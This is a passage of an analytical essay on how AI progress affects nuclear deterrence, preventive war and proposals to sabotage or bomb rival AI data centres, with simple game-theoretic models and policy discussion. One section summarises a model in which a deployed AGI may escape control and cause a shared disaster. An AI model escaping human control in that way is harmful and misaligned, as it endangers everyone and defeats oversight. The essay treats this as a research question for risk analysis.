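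The verdict on Russia conflates being outgrown with being disarmed. The Soviet Union kept its arsenal to the end, and its collapse had political causes that an American government could not simply reproduce. North Korea has lived for decades beside far richer enemies. A richer rival could still take things from Russia one at a time, each too small to justify a nuclear reply. The essay describes this as a likely route for a leading state, but notes that nobody knows in advance which demand would provoke such a reply.

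Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress turns into military advantage with how fast threatened states adapt. If the first is faster, a window of vulnerability opens. Suppose the leading state needs five years to build the satellites and interceptors for a disarming strike, and the lagging state needs four years to build an answer. If the lagging state notices at once, it finishes a year early. If it notices after two years, it is exposed for a year. Secrecy can therefore open a window even when the defender can build faster than the attacker.

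Bracken (2026), a Yale political scientist, accepts in his commentary *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* that AI can now track moving targets that used to be safe, but argues that no technical advantage lasts long because rivals copy it or find a counter. He still expects the next 15 years to be more dangerous. A short-lived lead could be enough for an attacker, since the strike would take less than an hour. But the attacker would have to know that it had such a lead, and the lagging state would have to worry without knowing whether its rival had one.

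### How fear changes the decision to attack

In the earlier model, a declining state whose deterrent guaranteed it 0.4 of the stake had no reason to attack once the cost of war, C, reached 0.4. That guarantee was worth 0.9 × (0.4 × 10) = 3.6. If there is a chance *r* that the leading state will disarm it before the second period, and a disarmed state keeps nothing, the value of peace falls by 3.6*r*. War then becomes unattractive only when C is at least 0.4 + 3.6*r*.

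As before, C is the chance of retaliation times the loss it would cause, L, which the table takes as 50.

| Chance that the leading state will disarm the lagging one (*r*) | Cost needed to prevent war | Chance of retaliation needed if L = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 2.6% |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 4.4% |
| 1 | 4 | 8% |

A lagging state that is certain to lose its deterrent is ten times as hard to deter as one that is confident of keeping it, but the leading state's own weapons would normally be enough. A Chinese attack on the American nuclear force would leave perhaps eight to ten American missile submarines at sea, and no Chinese planner could put the chance of retaliation as low as 8 per cent. Even at 50 per cent, C would be 25, more than six times the value required in the bottom row. Fear of being disarmed therefore does not by itself make an all-out attack on a nuclear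 power sensible.

Fear of being disarmed weakens deterrence more when retaliation is doubtful. If the lagging state thought a smaller attack would achieve as much as a war but had only a 5 per cent chance of bringing a nuclear reply, C would be 2.5, which would prevent the attack only if *r* were below about 58 per cent. Most limited attacks would achieve less than a war, so they would become appealing at a higher *r*, but a threat to the lagging state's deterrent could still prompt one long before it threatened to cause an all-out war.

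The *r* in the model is what the lagging state's leaders believe, not what engineers could establish. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who wrote another essay in the same collection, argues that decisionmakers' beliefs about AI matter more for stability than the pace of the technology. He cites Japan in 1941, whose leaders started a disastrous war because the alternative looked worse to them. But he also warns against assuming that China's leaders share this fear. They might be content to let American companies reach AGI first and then copy them, believing that China would be better at using it. A government with that plan would see an attack on its rival's AI program as destroying something it hoped to acquire.

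### Where the model is weakest

The most doubtful assumption is that a disarmed state loses only its share of the stake. A disarming strike with nuclear weapons might kill millions of its people. If the strike did damage worth 20 on the model's scale, the cost needed to prevent war would be 0.4 + 21.6*r*, so at *r* = 0.5 the chance of retaliation would have to be 22 per cent instead of 4.4. If the strike were as bad as retaliation, at 50, the required chance would be about 49 per cent. In that extreme case, the lagging state attacks roughly when the danger of being struck exceeds the danger of retaliation. This is the reasoning behind a preemptive attack, and a severe crisis could produce it quickly. Pimpale describes a milder possibility, in which the leading state shows what it can do and the rival gives in without a fight. The original figure of 3.6*r* fits that case better.

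The model also overstates the value of war. It gives the lagging state an even chance of winning now and treats victory as a permanent solution, though it is hard to say what winning would mean against a country with thousands of warheads. If the chance of victory were 30 per cent, the lagging state would gain nothing from war unless *r* were above 44 per cent, even if the war did it no harm. With *r* = 1, the chance of retaliation needed to deter war would be 4 per cent, half the figure in the table.

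The required cost also depends on when the lagging state expects to lose its deterrent. If it expected to keep the deterrent for another five periods and then certainly lose it, the required cost would rise to about 2.5 instead of 4. The lagging state could also have a motive for preventive war without fearing a disarming strike. If its guaranteed share shrank by a tenth each period, as it would under the salami tactics in the forum essay, the required cost would be 2.1, nearly the same as for an even chance of losing everything at once.

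### A model in which deterrence disappears

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) uses a different kind of model and reaches a much bleaker result. Two states race to deploy an AGI worth V, and the first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the AGI works as intended, and the winner takes the prize except for a share S, which goes to the loser. With probability 1 − π it escapes control and causes a disaster D that harms both states equally.

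Each state compares deploying first with coming second. Because both states suffer D in either case, it drops out of the comparison, and a state deploys as soon as V exceeds I ÷ ((1 − 2S) × π). If I is 1, π is one half and the loser gets nothing, that threshold is 2. With the disaster counted, deploying brings a net gain only when V exceeds 102 if D is 100, or 1,002 if D is 1,000. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region." A larger D widens this region, but a state still deploys once V exceeds 2.

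Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state can safely wait because its rival fears retaliation. The more damage retaliation would do, the higher the threshold for a first strike. In the AGI race, according to Tan, no state has a credible second strike because the winner dominates the loser in every field.

The model assumes that last claim, and much of the result follows from it. If the loser's nuclear weapons protected 0.4 of the prize, as they protect 0.4 of the stake in the earlier model, the threshold for racing would rise from 2 to 10. The race would be less urgent because second place would be bearable. The size of the disaster would still make no difference, so Tan's argument is correct on that point. A nuclear threat can discourage a government from trying to dominate its rival, because that is a choice, but it cannot discourage an accident that neither government intends.

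Tan also acknowledges a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which two states do cooperate when the danger of misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. The results differ partly because the states in that model are deciding whether to race, while Tan's are already racing and each expects the other to continue.

### What a lagging state could know

When the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, American and British aircraft collected radioactive dust from the air on paper filters. Some senior American officials still refused to believe it until they saw more evidence. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* argues that there will be no comparable way to detect superintelligence, and that even the state that builds it may take time to recognize what it has.

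Public measures of AI progress are not much help to China in judging whether a rival could use AI to track its mobile missiles. METR, a research group that estimates the length of tasks AI models can complete, said in May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Better tests would still leave the question open, because a model could excel at software and mathematics without helping anyone follow a missile truck, while a less impressive one trained on secret radar images might do it very well.

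Winter-Levy distinguishes between preparations that rivals can watch, such as building large numbers of sensors and interceptors, and using AI to get more out of intelligence that the United States already collects. That use of AI could improve suddenly without any outward sign. Pimpale adds that a government planning a surprise strike could disguise what it does build, for example by presenting orbital weapons as data centres in space, although this would break the treaty that bans nuclear weapons in orbit. A lagging state would therefore learn little from seeing nothing unusual.

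In the model, uncertainty about *r* does not reduce the motive to attack. A government that thought *r* was equally likely to be 0 or 1 would act as if it were 0.5. It would have a reason to wait if it expected to learn the truth before its chance of winning fell. Real governments may not average this way, because officials whose job is to plan for the worst tend to push the estimate up, as KGB headquarters may have done in the 1980s.

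Political scientist Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the RAND collection, concludes that the long ambiguous period before AGI is more dangerous than its arrival. She suggests that a fast and transparent race might be safer than a slow and murky one. Miles Brundage disagrees in the same volume, because he thinks speed makes companies and governments cut corners on safety and security. Transparency would correct a lagging nuclear state's exaggerated fears, but speed would leave it less time to respond to justified ones. A leading state also has little reason to be transparent just because it is moving fast.

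Uncertainty could also encourage caution. The Modern War Institute expects it to drive arms races and more aggressive spying, but also to make leaders less confident in a first strike of their own. Winter-Levy observes that leaders know what a nuclear war would look like but can only guess how bad losing an AI race would be. Most of them would probably give more weight to nuclear war because it is the more familiar disaster.

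### More weapons, dispersal or a treaty

A government that fears disarmament can try to lower *r* instead of attacking. If a build-up costing 0.3 on the model's scale cut *r* from 0.5 to 0.1, the cost needed to prevent war would fall from 2.2 to 1.06, including the cost of the build-up. The chance of retaliation needed would halve, to about 2 per cent. China's new silos look like a build-up of this kind. Pimpale accepts that more weapons would work in the short term, but expects the leading state to counter each one for less than it cost the lagging state. If his forecast about costs is wrong, or the gap is short, a build-up could keep working indefinitely.

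Dispersing the weapons is quicker and would protect them against a surprise attack in peacetime, but it makes accidents more likely. Winter-Levy lists other protective measures with the same drawback, such as driving launchers faster and using the radio less. In the model, cutting *r* from 0.5 to 0.1 is worth 1.44. If an accidental nuclear war would be a loss of 50, an added risk of about 2.9 per cent would cancel the benefit.

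Goldstein and Salib consider more desperate measures. A state could build an automatic system that launches its weapons unless officials regularly cancel the order with a secret code. It could also threaten to set off a hidden stockpile on its own soil, which no missile shield could stop, in the hope that the prospect of climate damage would frighten everyone. They regard such measures as extraordinarily dangerous. With the automatic system, for example, a failed computer or a lost code could launch the weapons by accident. North Korea declared a similar policy in 2022, saying it would launch automatically if an attack endangered its command of its nuclear forces.

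A treaty could reduce *r* without adding weapons. The two sides might limit radar satellites, interceptors or the computing power devoted to military research. Pimpale doubts that the leading state would agree, because it would be giving up an advantage and the lagging state would not. But the leading state would also benefit, because its rival would have less reason to attack, launch on warning or give junior officers the authority to fire, all of which endanger the leading state's cities. The commitment problem would remain. Mueller expects rivals to believe actions over words, so not building certain systems would be more convincing than promising restraint.

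Governments have made little progress even on easier subjects. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, the nuclear states have not held sustained discussions on how each will keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. Limits on satellites and interceptors would at least apply to hardware the other side can count. Because a disarming strike needs a lot of it, a treaty could hold *r* down even if neither side could measure the other's AI. But the treaty could not cover better software for using satellites already in orbit, and those satellites also have civilian and conventional military uses that no great power would readily give up.

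## Attacks on a nuclear-armed rival's data centres

A lagging state could attack its rival's AI program and leave the rival's nuclear forces alone. The program depends on data centres, large buildings full of specialized chips. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* describes training clusters of more than 100,000 chips and predicts that a single training run will before long need up to a gigawatt of power, enough for a city. Anyone can find sites that large in satellite images. Bombing them would kill far fewer people than a strike on missile bases and would leave the rival able to retaliate, so the rival would find it harder to make a convincing nuclear threat to protect them.

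### The proposals

The best-known proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after mutual assured destruction, which Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang put forward in 2025. They expect that if a state makes an aggressive bid to be the only one with superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks to bomb or missile strikes on data centres. They think the United States and China are already in this position because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

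Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* summarizes the argument's starting claim, that the first state to build superintelligence could dominate the world by using its lead to develop still better AI and stronger cyber weapons. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes the next step, in which great powers fear for their survival and use force against a rival's chips or their power supply.

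The commitment problem stops the two sides from making a deal, because nobody could punish a dominant state for breaking its promises. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* puts the chance that superintelligence would make a state this dominant at more than 50 per cent. A reader who had investigated the same question replied that the chance was below 10 per cent, mainly because a secure second strike is hard to undermine.

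MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. Nuclear retaliation deters because of the harm it inflicts, whether or not it undoes the attack. Sabotage inflicts much less harm, so it deters mainly by denying the rival the advantage it seeks from AI. The threat therefore works only if the sabotage would stop the project and the saboteur would detect the rival's bid for AI dominance in time.

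The more controversial proposal is Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI*, which the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published in August 2026. Stokes, who worked on national security under Obama, assumes for the sake of argument that AGI is imminent or already exists, and asks how the United States and China would behave. The nine recommendations in his summary include rehearsing, in a simulated crisis, whether and when Washington should step in to keep China from reaching AGI, preparing to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first, and opening diplomatic channels with China on AI.

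Press accounts made this sound more like a call for attacks. TechRadar's headline, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, presents bombing as Stokes's advice. But the passages it quotes describe options for a state that has fallen behind, beginning with sabotage and cyberattack, and Stokes calls bombing the most dangerous. TechRadar also claims that the report treats AGI as inevitable, while CNAS expressly declines to judge whether it will emerge. At the top of the article, TechRadar writes that cyberattacks "wouldn't result in full-scale retaliation," but Stokes wrote that they "might not."

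Other outlets quoted different parts of the report. Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures* includes Stokes's remark that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions." The Bulgarian Dir.bg's *Съветник на Обама* criticises him for not considering how China would respond, but quotes his warning that bombing would cross a threshold the two countries have never crossed. Stokes does not recommend bombing, but he wants officials to rehearse the decision. An exercise to test when to intervene assumes that there might be a time to do so.

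RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise, run six times, in which participants advise the president after American spies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. The spies' report is about China's intentions and leaves uncertain what it will achieve. A real president would probably have to decide on evidence no better than that.

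The Chinese reply focused on nuclear weapons. A commentary in the state newspaper Global Times, *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, notes that both countries are nuclear powers and that the meaning of a strike on Chinese data centres "needs no elaboration." The commentary hints at nuclear retaliation, but China's declared policy is much more restrained.

### Declared policy on non-nuclear attack

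The three largest nuclear powers have each stated when they might use nuclear weapons against an attacker that has not used them. None of these statements mentions AI data centres by name.

| | Declared policy on non-nuclear attack | Whether it could cover a strike on data centres |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Would consider nuclear use only in extreme circumstances | Yes, if the president judged the attack serious enough |
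| Russia | Allows nuclear use if a conventional attack critically threatens sovereignty or territorial integrity, or on reliable warning of a massive air attack crossing the border | Yes, if the raid were large |
| China | Will never use nuclear weapons first, whatever the circumstances | No |

The American wording is the loosest. In 2018, the first Trump administration's nuclear policy review listed significant attacks on civilian infrastructure among the circumstances that might justify nuclear use. The Biden administration's 2022 review referred more vaguely to a narrow range of non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects. A president could read either review as covering the loss of the country's leading AI program, but would not have to.

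Russia's 2024 doctrine also allows nuclear use once Russia has reliable information that large numbers of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones have taken off and are crossing its border. An attack on data centres with hundreds of missiles would meet that condition, which does not depend on the target. Ukraine has sent more than a hundred drones into Russia on many nights without a nuclear reply, so the clause is a poor guide to when Russia would use nuclear weapons. Russia also has few AI sites that a rival would want to attack.

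Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. That promise would rule out a nuclear response even if the United States bombed every data centre in China with conventional weapons, but the Pentagon does not take it literally. It has told Congress that China would probably consider a nuclear response to a conventional attack that threatened its nuclear forces or their command, or that did damage comparable to a nuclear strike. There is also a commitment problem, because China would have the strongest reason to break the promise in the very war it was supposed to cover.

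### Whether anyone would believe a nuclear threat

A government could threaten to answer a strike on its data centres with nuclear weapons, but the attacker would consider whether carrying out the threat would make sense after the strike. It usually would not, because a nuclear reply cannot rebuild a data centre. Suppose the defender lost 0.5 in the raid and expected to lose another 1.5 in later raids, on the scale used above for India and Pakistan, where nuclear devastation is a loss of 100. Even if a nuclear reply were certain to stop the later raids, it would be worthwhile only if its chance of leading to general nuclear war were below 1.5 per cent. Few governments would put the risk that low after using a nuclear weapon against another nuclear power.

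The defender could also respond by bombing the attacker's data centres, ports or air bases, and these threats are much easier to believe than a nuclear one. Russia did not use nuclear weapons after losing nuclear-capable bombers, and Pakistan did not use them after India bombed an air base near its nuclear headquarters. Data centres are less provocative targets than either. This is another instance of the stability–instability paradox, and it suggests that nuclear weapons would give data centres little direct protection against a small raid.

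Indirect protection is stronger. Thomas Schelling pointed out that a state can deter by starting a process that neither side fully controls, and an attack on a rival's homeland would start such a process. Several features of data centres make it more dangerous than it looks.

Some of China's main computing hubs are in Gansu and Inner Mongolia, where a national program has steered data centres inland for cheap power and land. Each also holds one of China's new nuclear missile silo fields. The hubs and the silos are hundreds of kilometers apart, but a Chinese officer who saw American bombers heading for Gansu would not know which they were aiming at, and China is preparing to launch its silo missiles on warning.

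A Chinese attack on American data centres could be misread even more easily. China has no bomber in service that can reach the American mainland and return, so it would have to use submarines, smuggled drones or very long-range missiles. The Pentagon thinks China may be exploring intercontinental missiles with conventional warheads. American radars could not tell these from nuclear missiles, and the president would have less than half an hour to decide which they were.

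Armed forces also rent computing from commercial providers. If the same buildings hosted military communications or intelligence software, a strike meant to delay an AI program might blind some of the defender's forces, and the defender could mistake it for the start of a disarming strike. The attacker might not know what else was running there. Governments could reduce this risk at modest cost by keeping anything connected with nuclear command out of the data centres where companies train frontier models.

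Covert sabotage carries less risk of this kind, because it kills nobody and the victim may not know who did it. But a state that found foreign software in its data centres might worry about what else the intruder had entered. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, raise the danger that the victim finds nothing. A government might then enter a confrontation confident in systems its rival had already compromised, and both sides might go to war expecting to do well.

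### Data centres as targets in the war with Iran

The 2026 war with Iran showed that governments will attack data centres. In March Iran reportedly hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. According to Georgia Tech, a missile, apparently American or Israeli, struck a Tehran data centre belonging to the state-owned Bank Sepah on 11 March, and Iranian state media claimed an attack on an Oracle site in Dubai on 2 April. The Washington Times (2026) reports that one data centre hit early in the war, which may have been the Bank Sepah site, processed payments for Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The Guard also reportedly threatened Stargate, an AI data centre in the Emirates, if American forces bombed Iran's electricity grid.

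These attacks are good evidence that ordinary missiles and drones can shut down data centres, which are big, unhardened and unable to run without electricity or cooling. They provide almost no evidence about nuclear deterrence, because the Emirates, Bahrain and Iran have no nuclear weapons, the war was already under way, and the sites in the Gulf mostly served ordinary businesses. Iran had also just been firing at American military bases, so Amazon being American was unlikely to restrain it.

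The Gulf strikes matter more for decisions about where to build data centres. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) argues that these decisions are becoming strategic as well as commercial, and that governments should settle which kinds of computing can go to which countries before today's investments become too costly to reverse. Nuclear threats protect a country's allies less reliably than its own territory, so a rival that would not dare to bomb a data centre in Texas might bomb an American company's training site in Abu Dhabi, or encourage someone else to.

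### How many sites an attacker would have to hit

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, thinks the threat behind mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is not credible. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither the United States nor China could destroy the hundreds of sites involved without using nuclear weapons, and that neither would have reliable enough intelligence to try. Using nuclear weapons to stop an AI program would turn the limited conflict the attacker wanted into a nuclear war.

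Suppose China had 300 relevant sites and each needed eight bombs, aimed at its halls, cooling plant and electrical substation. Those two figures are invented but plausible, and they imply 2,400 bombs. The United States has 19 B-2 stealth bombers, each able to carry 16 large guided bombs, so the whole fleet would have to make about eight trips through some of the densest air defences in the world. Cruise missiles would hit some of the targets, but the United States would need most of its missiles for the war that followed. China could do far less against the American interior.

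An attacker could concentrate on the biggest sites instead. If the ten largest held half of the country's AI computing, five bombers carrying 80 bombs could in principle destroy that half. The United States has flown a raid of this size, sending seven B-2s against Iran in June 2025, although Chinese defences are much stronger than Iran's were. Mazarr's objection is therefore weaker against a raid on a few giant training centres than against an attempt to destroy a whole program.

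The smaller raid would achieve less, because half of the country's computing would survive. Suppose the leading AI project had been using 20 per cent of the national total. After the raid, the government could take over every surviving data centre and give the project all of their computing, which is 50 per cent of the original total. Other users would suffer, but the project would have two and a half times its original computing. Even if bombs destroyed three-quarters of the total, the remaining 25 per cent would exceed the project's original share. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI*, a modelling exercise from July 2026, finds that such nationalization can offset much of the damage.

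New chips would also keep arriving. If a country's stock of AI computing doubles every year, the country will install as much in the coming year as it has in total today. If an attack destroyed the entire stock but left the chip factories and the rest of the supply chain working, a year later the country would have as much computing as on the day of the attack, putting it about one year behind. If the attack destroyed half the stock, the country would be about five months behind at that point.

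Real delays would be longer, because replacement chips need buildings and power, and large transformers can take years to arrive. They would be longer still if the war cut off the supply of chips, since most of the best ones come from Taiwan. The July model estimates that even extensive attacks on computing would delay AI by roughly one to five years. It leaves open whether a blockade of Taiwan would be fatal to American AI or only set it back.

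An attack also cannot destroy what the rival has learned. Its engineers would still know which methods worked, and a finished model fits on a few hard drives that could be carried to another city. Bombing a data centre after it has produced AGI would not destroy the AGI, though it would limit how many copies could run at once.

The attacker would therefore want to strike before that point, but might not know when it was near. Outsiders can estimate a data centre's capacity from satellite images, but they can't see which algorithms it is running. CNAS itself warns that AGI's emergence may be neither discrete nor observable. In October 1962 Kennedy had photographs of missiles that were not yet ready to fire, which gave him a reason to act that week. A president watching Chinese AI might see only slightly better models every few months. Waiting a little longer would seem reasonable each time,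 and an early strike would look to the rest of the world like an unprovoked attack on ordinary computers.

### What a delay is worth

A strike would mostly delay the rival, so its value depends on how the lagging state would fare once the delay ended. In the earlier model the disputed stake was worth 1 per period. Suppose a period is one year and the lagging state now receives half of the stake, but expects only 0.1 a year once its rival reaches superintelligence next year. A strike that postponed this by two years would be worth 0.4 × (0.9 + 0.81), or about 0.68. If nuclear war is a loss of 100, the strike makes sense only if it raises the probability of one by less than about 0.68 percentage points.

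| Delay caused by the strike | Highest added risk of nuclear war worth taking | The same, if the lagging state also sees an even chance that its rival would then disarm it, at a cost of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| 2 years | 0.7% | 5.0% |
| 5 years | 1.5% | 10.7% |
| Permanent | 3.6% | 26.1% |

These figures leave out conventional retaliation, which would lower all of them. They also assume that superintelligence is certain to produce the feared result. The 1.5 per cent figure for a five-year delay falls to about 0.7 per cent if the chance of that result is 50 per cent, as given in the essay on AI and war, and to below 0.2 per cent if it is 10 per cent, as given by the essay's critic. A government that mainly fears losing influence therefore has very little reason to bomb a nuclear power's data centres, but one that fears being disarmed could rationally accept a risk many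 times higher.

CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* argues that China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat to the United States, because nuclear deterrence keeps the country secure. A government that believed this would have no need to strike a rival's data centres. The argument is weaker for a country that doubts its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, and China has more reason for such doubt than the United States.

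Leaders may not calculate so carefully. Rendall and colleagues note that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments could reach very different conclusions about who is ahead. They add that fear of a first strike, even if unjustified, might make states quick to attack in a crisis. On this view, leaders might risk nuclear war over a threat that did not exist. Eric Drexler's *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* goes further, warning that a side that believes it is losing, rightly or wrongly, might consider extreme responses, potentially including nuclear ones.

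The Cuban missile crisis partly supports them. Kennedy reportedly accepted a chance of war of at least one in three, far above anything in the left-hand column. But he chose a blockade over an air strike, whereas bombing data centres would mean starting with an air strike.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated than if both defected. If the game is played once, the two countries sabotage each other, even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth.

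The risk of nuclear war can remove a state's incentive to sabotage a rival's data centres. Suppose cooperation gives each side a payoff of 3, mutual sabotage gives each 1, and a lone saboteur gets 4 while its victim gets 0. Sabotage is then always better by 1. If each act of sabotage also adds some chance of a nuclear war that would lower each side's payoff by 100, sabotage becomes the worse choice once that added chance exceeds 1 per cent. A quiet cyberattack probably adds less risk than that and a bombing raid on the rival's territory probably adds more, so mutual sabotage by cyberattack could be common while neither side bombs the other.

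### When a preventive attack is likeliest

The most direct study of the problem is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the RAND researchers Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash. They develop a framework of variables that affect the pressure for preventive war and apply it to AGI in three scenarios. They judge that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

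Fearon's and Powell's models of the commitment problem show which variables should matter most, and the evidence on data centres bears on each:

- The larger the expected shift in power, the stronger the motive. Superintelligence could in theory bring the largest shift ever, but CNAS and Fearon both doubt that it would turn into dominance automatically.
- A lasting shift is worth more to prevent than a brief one. If spies or rival laboratories soon closed the gap, the attacker would have risked a war to avoid a few bad years.
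- Leaders must be confident that the shift is coming. They cannot observe progress toward AGI well, and the best public forecasts differ by decades.
- The attack must work. Against an AI program it would probably delay the result by a few years at most.
- The attack must be cheap enough. Against a nuclear power it risks a loss far greater than the stake.
- Cheaper alternatives weaken the motive. A lagging state can steal the technology, copy it or build more missiles.

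Only the size of the shift in power points clearly toward war, and that depends on what leaders believe. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew this lesson in his newsletter, Import AI, from the later version of the RAND paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. He concludes that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. He sees an awkward choice for government advisers, because telling leaders how powerful AI may become could give them a motive to attack, while keeping quiet would leave them unprepared. MAIM has the same difficulty, since it needs leaders to take superintelligence seriously enough to threaten force over it.

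A state with a monopoly on AGI might be more likely to attack than a rival without it. The monopolist already knows how valuable the technology is, and could use it to find targets, plan the attack and defend itself against retaliation. The rival would be attacking a state that might already have better weapons than any seen before.

The American atomic monopoly is the obvious counterexample, since the United States did not attack the Soviet program between 1945 and 1949. One explanation given above is that Americans thought they had years to spare. Pimpale estimates that the American lead over China in AI is about seven months, so an American monopoly on AGI might be too short for such complacency. But China's nuclear deterrent would protect its program whether it trailed or led, so an American president who attacked to keep a monopoly would face the same risk of escalation.

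### Making an attack less useful

Mazarr's alternative to MAIM is mutual restraint, assurances between the two governments, and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) develop the resilience part in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*. Borrowing from measures that steadied the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War, they want the United States to build an AI industry that can absorb an attack, as well as defences against new weapons that a rival's AI might produce. Their strategy does not aim to win the AI race or to slow it.

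Spare transformers, dispersed sites and stored chips could make a strike less worthwhile by shortening the delay it causes. If they cut that delay from five years to one, the highest nuclear risk that an attacker should accept falls from 1.5 to 0.4 per cent, or from 10.7 to 2.6 per cent if the attacker fears being disarmed (see the table above). Unlike a missile shield, these measures do not threaten any state's deterrent, so a rival has less reason to respond by building more weapons.

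Making AI programs resilient, for example by dispersing them across many sites, conflicts with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on AI projects remaining easy to sabotage, so that nobody can race to superintelligence safely. If both countries made their programs resilient, neither could stop the other by conventional means, and a frightened lagging state would have only its nuclear threats left. War over data centres would be less likely, but the lagging state's fear of being disarmed would be harder to relieve. Dispersal also makes security harder, because spies could enter any additional site and guards would have to protect it.
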